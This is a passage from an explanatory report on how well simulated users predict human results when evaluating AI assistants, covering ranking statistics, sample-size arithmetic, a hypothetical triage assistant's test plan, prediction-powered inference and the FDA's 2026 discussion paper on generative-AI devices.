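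*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models on how well they handled users' emotions. The simulated user keeps a running score of its distress and its trust in the assistant, and the final values determine the result. Each of two simulators favoured the model it was built on. With those models removed, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, though two simulators can agree because they share faults. The rankings' correlations with people's preferences were lower, at 0.82 and 0.70.

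### Simulated users and people

Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues studied this question before today's language models, in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020). They built 16 systems that help users find restaurants, trains and other services. They tested all 16 with an agenda-based simulator on 1,000 user goals, then had 100 people try each of five of the systems.

| System | Success with simulator | Success with people |
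|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 62% |
| 16 | 48.5% | 23% |
| 11 | 47.7% | 23% |
| 13 | 40.4% | 14% |
| 6 | 27.8% | 27% |

System 1 ranked first both times, but System 6 went from last to second. Of the ten pairs of systems, six were in the same order both times, three were reversed and one was tied in the human testing, so τ is 0.3. Takanobu and colleagues concluded that simulation was a valid alternative to human testing, especially early in development. They based this partly on correlations of 0.46 to 0.72. They calculated these separately for each system, so the correlations can't show whether simulation ranks the systems correctly.

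They also found that rankings could reverse between single-turn tests of a component and conversations with the whole system. One sentence generator matched reference replies better than a simpler one (51.6 against 33.1 on a standard scale), but otherwise identical systems succeeded in 43.0% of conversations with that generator and 80.9% with the simpler one.

Much of the recent work on the sim-to-real gap can't be used to compare rankings. Seshadri and colleagues tested only one assistant, as did Zhou, Sun and colleagues, so both groups measured only how far simulated scores are from human scores.

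SimulatorArena allows a comparison because people and simulated users rated the same nine assistants. For maths tutoring, Dou and colleagues report a Kendall's tau between 0.67 and 0.89 depending on the simulator, which means that people and simulated users ranked 30 to 34 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the same order. For writing documents, tau was only 0.06 to 0.34. People had rated most of the assistants about equally on this task, apart from two weak Phi-3 models, so there was little difference between assistants for the simulators to reproduce.

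In the document results with full user profiles, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between simulated and human scores was 0.93, but tau was 0.28. The two weak models scored so far below the rest that they produced the high correlation almost by themselves, which makes it a misleading guide to rank order. The profiles did not clearly help to rank the nine maths tutors either. Tau was 0.89 for a simulator without a profile and 0.72 for one with the profile that Dou and colleagues preferred, although that profile better matched people's ratings of single conversations and of the 27 smaller groups.

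Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions between people and AI agents. They ranked nine agents by how often users accepted, corrected or rejected the work, and took the human ranking from about 1,000 other sessions per agent. The simulator that came closest to the human ranking ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents the same way (a tau of 0.67). The simulator that best matched people's overall behaviour matched the human order on only 26 pairs (0.44). The same judge model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any bias it had towards particular agents could have raised the agreement.

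Tau can also stay fairly high even if the simulated user has a serious fault. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told a simulated user to favour one agent, rank agreement fell by only 0.04, because most pairs of agents didn't include that one.

The highest agreement comes from *PRISM-X* (2026), a large study that compares simulated and human preferences in 1,855 trials with 497 people. Over all the trials, model strengths estimated from two methods of simulation had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with those based on human rankings. Within a single trial, however, a person's own ratings and ranking had an average tau of only 0.57. Much of this noise evidently averages out over enough trials.

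### How much of a reversal could be chance?

The standard error of a success rate p over n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an assistant that scores 70% on 100 cases, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. If a second assistant scores 75% on 100 different cases, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 6.3 points

A five-point lead is smaller than its standard error. The evaluator can make that error much smaller by giving both assistants the same cases, since a hard case then lowers both scores. Suppose the results are as follows.

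| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 66 | 9 |
| A wrong | 4 | 21 |

A still scores 75% and B 70%, but only the 13 cases on which they differ affect the comparison. The standard error is now

√((0.09 + 0.04 − 0.05²) / 100) ≈ 3.6 points

Testing each assistant on different cases would have required about three times as many cases per assistant for the same precision. Even with shared cases, the 95% margin is 7 points, and the evaluator would need roughly 200 of them to reduce it to 5. Conversations require more cases because random differences between runs make the assistants disagree more often.

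A reversal in ranking is harder to establish than a lead. Suppose A is ahead of B by 5 points on these vignettes and behind by 5 in conversation, a change of 10 points. If the gap in each format has an independent standard error of 3.6 points, the standard error of the change is about 5 points, so the change is only just distinguishable from chance. The evaluator would have good reason to think that conversation lowered A's score relative to B's, but could not be confident about which assistant is better in either format.

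Rankings are less reliable when scores are close to the maximum. If several assistants score 97% or 98%, one unusual case can decide their order. That may explain why the correlation between results from the programming interface and the chat window was only 0.07 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that strong models have largely solved.

Judge models add their own errors. A judge that marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right shrinks a true gap of 5 points to 4 (5 × (1 − 2 × 0.1)), but keeps the order on average. Errors that favour one assistant can reverse the order. In the triage replication, the two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the prose replies to patient-style messages, and the best model scored only 7.5 points above the worst.

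By these standards, the evidence for real reversals is moderate outside medicine and weak within it. Takanobu and colleagues' comparison of Systems 13 and 6 is one of the better examples. System 13 led System 6 by 12.6 points with the simulator (standard error about 2) and trailed it by 13 points with people (standard error about 6). But this is one pair picked out of ten, and the technology is long obsolete. None of the medical reversals described here passes the same check.

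The medical studies show that conversation can affect similar assistants very differently. On KlinikeBench's written intake, DeepSeek-v4-pro scored about 3 points below GPT-5.4, and its score fell sharply in conversation. If it had started slightly ahead, the two would clearly have switched places. Such reversals probably occur among the many pairs of assistants that nobody has tested both ways.

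### When the order is enough

An evaluator needs only the ranking when choosing among assistants that are all acceptable, or when checking whether a new version is better than the old one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulators inflate success rates, but they still consider these simulators useful for broad comparisons between models. The simulator has to treat the candidates alike, so it shouldn't be built on one of them.

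The level of the scores matters when a decision depends on a threshold or a comparison with something outside the test. If three assistants miss 20%, 25% and 30% of emergencies, a perfect ranking identifies the best one but can't show that it is safe to release. A developer also needs the level to estimate how many users will get bad advice, as does anyone who asks whether an assistant is better than what people already use. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, relying on the simulated users would have led to the wrong answer to that last question even if they had ranked the three models perfectly.

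## How should an evaluator combine the methods?

An evaluator should start with the claim they want to make and choose the cheapest test that could prove it wrong. Vignettes are enough to test a claim about the assistant's medical knowledge, and simulated users are enough to test whether it asks the right questions. Testing whether people benefit requires real users and a control group.

A developer who wants to claim that an assistant benefits people should still run the cheaper tests first. An assistant that gives bad advice when it has all the facts is unlikely to help people who supply only some of them.

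### What do 10,000 conversations cost?

Johri and colleagues estimated how long 10,000 conversations would take with language models as patients and graders, and how long with people.

| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the patient | 48 to 72 hours of computing | About 500 hours |
| Grading | 15 to 16 hours of expert review | About 650 hours |

The human figures are based on about three minutes to act out each conversation and four to grade it. Much of the time saved on grading comes from checking fewer conversations. The experts read only 180, a third of them twice, which takes 16 hours at four minutes per reading. A judge model graded the diagnoses and agreed with the experts 93% of the time. An evaluator with human actors could use the same judge, so simulation mainly saves the 500 hours of acting.

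Three minutes is short, though. In the video study by Nagda and colleagues, doctors' consultations with actors averaged 9.3 minutes, and 10,000 consultations of that length would take 1,550 hours. The estimate also leaves out preparing the cases. If three doctors each spent five minutes agreeing on the right answer to each of 2,000 cases, that would take another 500 hours, whoever played the patients.

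### One assistant, four tests

Suppose a company has built an assistant that tells adults whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department. The evaluator prepares 2,200 cases that reflect what people ask such assistants, then adds 300 emergencies because a representative sample would contain too few.

| Test | Set-up | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | The 300 emergencies in clinical and everyday wording, each with a letter answer and a free-text answer | The assistant often fails to recognise these emergencies when it has the facts |
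| Scripted conversations | The same emergencies, with answers written in advance | It often misses them because it doesn't ask, or doesn't use the answers |
| Generated conversations | The 2,200 everyday cases, with three simulators and three levels of disclosure | It succeeds only with a forthcoming patient or one particular simulator |
| Real people | 200 people with the assistant and 200 without, on 200 of the everyday cases | People decide no better with it than without it |

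An assistant that recognises all 300 emergencies in the vignettes may still miss some similar ones, but the evaluator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of them (3/300).

The vignettes vary in wording and answer format because either can change a score unpredictably. If the assistant misses the headache in all four versions, it probably lacks the knowledge, or the answer key is wrong. If it fails only when it must pick a letter, the evaluator should read the free-text answers before attributing the failure to the assistant. A doctor also needs to check the rewording. In the triage replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, an independent doctor found that rewriting had changed the content or urgency of 8 of the 60 vignettes, and the researchers replaced them.

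In the generated conversations, language models from three developers play each patient. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) took a similar precaution by cross-checking its GPT-4.1 simulated users with Llama and Claude models. At the most open level, the patient answers every question fully. At the middle level, the patient is vague until the assistant asks again. At the most guarded level, the patient also hides sensitive facts until the assistant explains why it needs them. If the assistant does worse as patients become more guarded, it probably needs to follow up better. If its score depends mostly on which model plays the patient, the evaluator has learned more about the simulators than about the assistant.

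Nine conversations for each of the 2,200 cases is 19,800 conversations, which would cost about $2,000 at the ten cents each that Dou and colleagues paid. At a little over five dollars each, 400 participants would cost about the same, although medical scenarios may take longer than the maths problems and documents in their study.

The evaluator draws the 200 cases for the human test at random and gives each one to two people, one who uses the assistant and one who uses whatever they would normally use. This test can't replace the emergency cases, because it is too small to measure rare harm. If none of the 200 people using the assistant gets dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

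### Scripted or generated answers?

A conversation can follow a script in two ways. The simpler is for the evaluator to write the user's messages in advance and send them in a fixed order, whatever the assistant says. Dou and colleagues criticise tests of this kind for producing unnatural and shallow conversations. Luo and Gao (2026) point out in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* that a recorded "yes" or "that one" may also become incoherent when a new assistant asks a different question.

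The second way is to fix the answers but not their order, as the Dutch researchers did for their calls to out-of-hours telephone lines. Whenever the assistant asks how the headache began, the woman gives the same reply about the stairs. A program only has to match each question to an answer, so it can't invent a symptom such as a fever. The test is also highly repeatable, so differences between runs come almost entirely from the assistant.

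The drawback is that the author can't foresee every question. If 10% of questions have no scripted answer and the assistant asks six per conversation, 47% of conversations will contain at least one such question (1 − 0.9^6). These gaps penalise an assistant for asking good but unusual questions. The evaluator can reduce the problem by collecting the unanswered questions from every assistant, writing answers to them and running all the assistants again.

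A language model playing the user can answer almost anything, and it can also argue, misunderstand or change the subject. Its answers are generally accurate when the case description covers the question. In CRAFT-MD, the simulated patient answered such questions correctly more than 99.9% of the time. When the description didn't cover the question, the patient sometimes said the information was unavailable and sometimes denied the symptom. Johri and colleagues think this unreliability may have lowered the scores of the models being tested.

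Luo and Gao, who work at Meta, describe a compromise for testing business chatbots. They extract what the original user wanted and the answers that user gave. A language model then plays the user with instructions to raise every original request, add no new ones, and answer a question only if the extracted information contains the answer. It rewords a message only as much as the new conversation requires. They recommend checking four things before using such a simulator:

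- It keeps to the original requests.
- It stays in character.
- Its messages are understandable.
- Repeated runs with the same assistant give similar results.

The rules are sensible, but Luo and Gao publish no figures on how well their simulator meets them.

Scripted answers suit the hypothetical assistant's emergency cases, where a single symptom made up by the simulated user could change the right advice. For everyday cases, the evaluator can use generated answers to see how the assistant handles unplanned behaviour.

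### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

The evaluator now has results from 200 people who used the assistant and simulated results for all 2,200 cases. Pooling them would be a mistake, because the simulated results may be biased and would outweigh the human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate. Yet when those labels replaced human labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

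A better method uses the simulations only to judge whether the 200 cases were unusually easy or hard:

estimate = H + λ × (S_other − S_same)

H is the success rate of the 200 people. S_same is the simulated success rate on the same 200 cases, and S_other is the rate on the other 2,000. The weight λ is higher when the simulations predict the human results better.

Suppose people succeed in 44% of the 200 cases, while simulated users succeed in 58% of those cases and 60% of the others. With a λ of 0.7, the estimate is 44 + 0.7 × (60 − 58) = 45.4%. The estimate rises a little because the 200 cases seem to have been slightly harder than average. The 14-point gap between simulated users and people on the same cases has no effect, because it raises both simulated rates and cancels in the subtraction.

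Statisticians call this a control variate. The same formula is also known as prediction-powered inference, and *PPI++* (2023) added the adjustable weight to that method. To see how much it helps, let σ be the standard deviation of the human results, s that of the simulated ones, ρ the correlation between the two on the same case, and n the number of people. With very many simulations, S_other has almost no sampling error, and

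variance of the estimate ≈ (σ² − 2λρσs + λ²s²) / n

This is smallest when λ = ρσ/s. Substituting that value gives

variance ≈ (1 − ρ²) × σ² / n

The variance with people alone is σ²/n, so adding the simulations multiplies it by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.7, 200 human conversations combined with simulations are as informative as 200 / (1 − 0.49), or about 392, human conversations alone. With a correlation of zero, the best λ is zero and the simulations add nothing.

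*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) also shows that when the number of simulations, N, is limited, ρ² is multiplied by N/(n + N).

| Correlation | Equivalent number of people, unlimited simulations | With 2,000 simulated cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.35 | 228 | 225 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 259 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 361 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 759 |

The 2,000 cases have to be new, because rerunning the original 200 can't show whether they were harder than usual. Averaging several simulations of each case does remove some noise, though, and can raise the correlation.

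A correlation of 0.7 is probably optimistic. It has to hold between individual results, whereas the similar figures from SimulatorArena were for group averages. According to Hullman and colleagues, one team added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, and the combined estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) used model judgements to help estimate which of two assistants people prefer. This reduced the number of human ratings needed by up to 12.2% with an ordinary judge model and up to 24.8% with one trained on human ratings, which implies correlations of about 0.35 and 0.5. Neither study involved simulated conversations, so the correlation for a health assistant could be higher or lower.

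With the weight λ fixed at 1, the correction helps only if s² is less than 2ρσs (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). If human and simulated results vary equally, the correlation must be above 0.5, and a correlation of 0.35 would make the estimate's variance 30% higher than with people alone.

Evaluators therefore usually estimate λ from the data, but this also has drawbacks. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed results, the corrected estimate is slightly worse than the human one unless the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.07 with 200 people. Estimating λ and the success rate from the same people can also make the confidence interval too narrow. Evaluators can avoid this by splitting the people into halves and using each half to set λ for the other.

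When the evaluator compares two assistants on the same cases, the relevant correlation is between the simulated and real differences in the assistants' results. A simulator that predicts which cases are hard for both assistants, but not which assistant will do better on each, adds nothing to the comparison. Simulations of the assistant also can't make the control group's results more precise. With success rates near 44%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 200 users and 200 controls is about 9.7 points. Correcting the users' results with a correlation of 0.7 reduces the margin only to about 8.5 points.

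The correction also depends on how the evaluator chose the people and cases. The 200 cases must be a random sample of the whole set, and the simulator's training data must not include these participants' results. If the participants are young, well-educated people playing a part, the corrected estimate describes only similar people playing a part, no matter how many simulations the evaluator runs.

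A simulator may predict individual results better if it imitates the actual participants. *PRISM-X* gave each simulated user the profile of one real participant, including demographic details and a description of their values. In one version of the experiment, each simulated user also received the same instruction as that participant and talked to all four models before ranking them.

### What should a report state?

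Readers need enough detail to repeat a test and judge what its score means. A report should state at least the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Which facts the user volunteers, gives only when asked, or withholds |
| Simulator | The model and version, the full prompt and the limit on turns |
| Factual errors | How many of the user's statements contradict the case record or add to it, and how many conversations contain one |
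| Judge agreement | Who checked the judge model, on how many conversations, and how often it erred in each direction |
| Results by simulator | A separate score for each one as well as the average |
| Human participants | How many took part, who they were, how the researchers recruited them, and whether they had the problem or were playing a part |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues give a good example of the last item. They report that their participants were recruited through Prolific and were aged 18 to 80, with an average age of 39, and that 44% were women and 34% were not white. Fraile Navarro and colleagues would add to the list how far the results depend on the wording, answer format and scoring method.

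A judge model's agreement rate can mislead on its own. If doctors rate 95% of conversations as safe, a judge that calls every conversation safe agrees with them 95% of the time but catches no failures. Luo and Gao prefer the net detection rate, on which this judge would score 0. The rate is the share of real failures a judge catches minus the share of sound conversations it wrongly flags.

The team had used its own judges for more than a year before it first measured this rate. For failures that were the chatbot's fault, the rate was −0.022, no better than chance, although every measure of the separate components had looked acceptable. By the last reported audit, it had risen to 0.550. Even at that level, a true difference of 10 points between two assistants would appear as 5.5 points on average, if the judge made errors at the same rate for both.

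### What is the FDA considering?

In August 2026 the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, published a discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Covington (2026) reads the discussion paper as a sign that the FDA doesn't intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

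The FDA's proposal, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail, resembles the staged design. Developers would begin with large-scale tests that don't involve patients, then confirm the results in more realistic settings. The early tests would cover follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too soon, paraphrased inputs, repeated runs, and sending people to hospital too often or too rarely. Developers would have to test the finished product rather than the underlying model. Judges, including language models, would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer.

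For confirmation, the paper lists five approaches in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Tests on past patients' data.
2. Use in a clinic with the output hidden from the people giving care.
3. Conversations with trained actors.
4. Clinicians' review of real cases.
5. A study that follows patients from the start.

The amount of evidence a product needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain would count as high-risk, even though the product only gives information. The FDA doesn't expect every product to need a study with patients.

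### Should regulators require human testing before release?

The best argument for a requirement is that the other tests can miss a failure that affects everyone, as the vignettes and simulated users did in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. Such a failure may also be hard to spot after release. If someone with a bleed around the brain stays home on an assistant's advice, perhaps nobody will connect the outcome with the conversation.

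Opponents can reply that a study before release covers one version of a product and one group of people, and that developers may change the underlying model soon afterwards. Innolitics argues that the cost of such studies can bankrupt companies before they sell anything, and that monitoring after release catches failures nobody could have predicted. The company has an interest in this debate, since it builds AI products and prepares FDA applications for clients. The FDA is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that overly strict or loose rules could delay patients' access to useful products.

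These objections are much stronger against a long study with patients than against a test in which people play a part. A few hundred participants with imaginary illnesses face no medical risk, and paying them costs little compared with developing the product. But with a margin of error of almost 10 points, a test with 400 people could easily fail to show a real benefit of 5 points, so requiring proof of benefit from such a small test would block some useful assistants. A rule could instead require evidence that people don't do substantially worse with the assistant than without it.

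There is a good case for requiring a test of this kind before the first release of any assistant that advises people on urgent care. For later versions, developers could repeat the vignettes and simulations, and test with people again when those results change noticeably or the product interacts with users differently. Studies with patients make more sense for products that act on their own or whose mistakes could do severe harm.

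An FDA requirement might not cover the assistants that most people use, because the agency regulates products with a medical purpose, not language models as such, and people also ask general chatbots about their symptoms. MedTech Dive reports that consumer tools are spreading while no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, cites one narrow product, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision.
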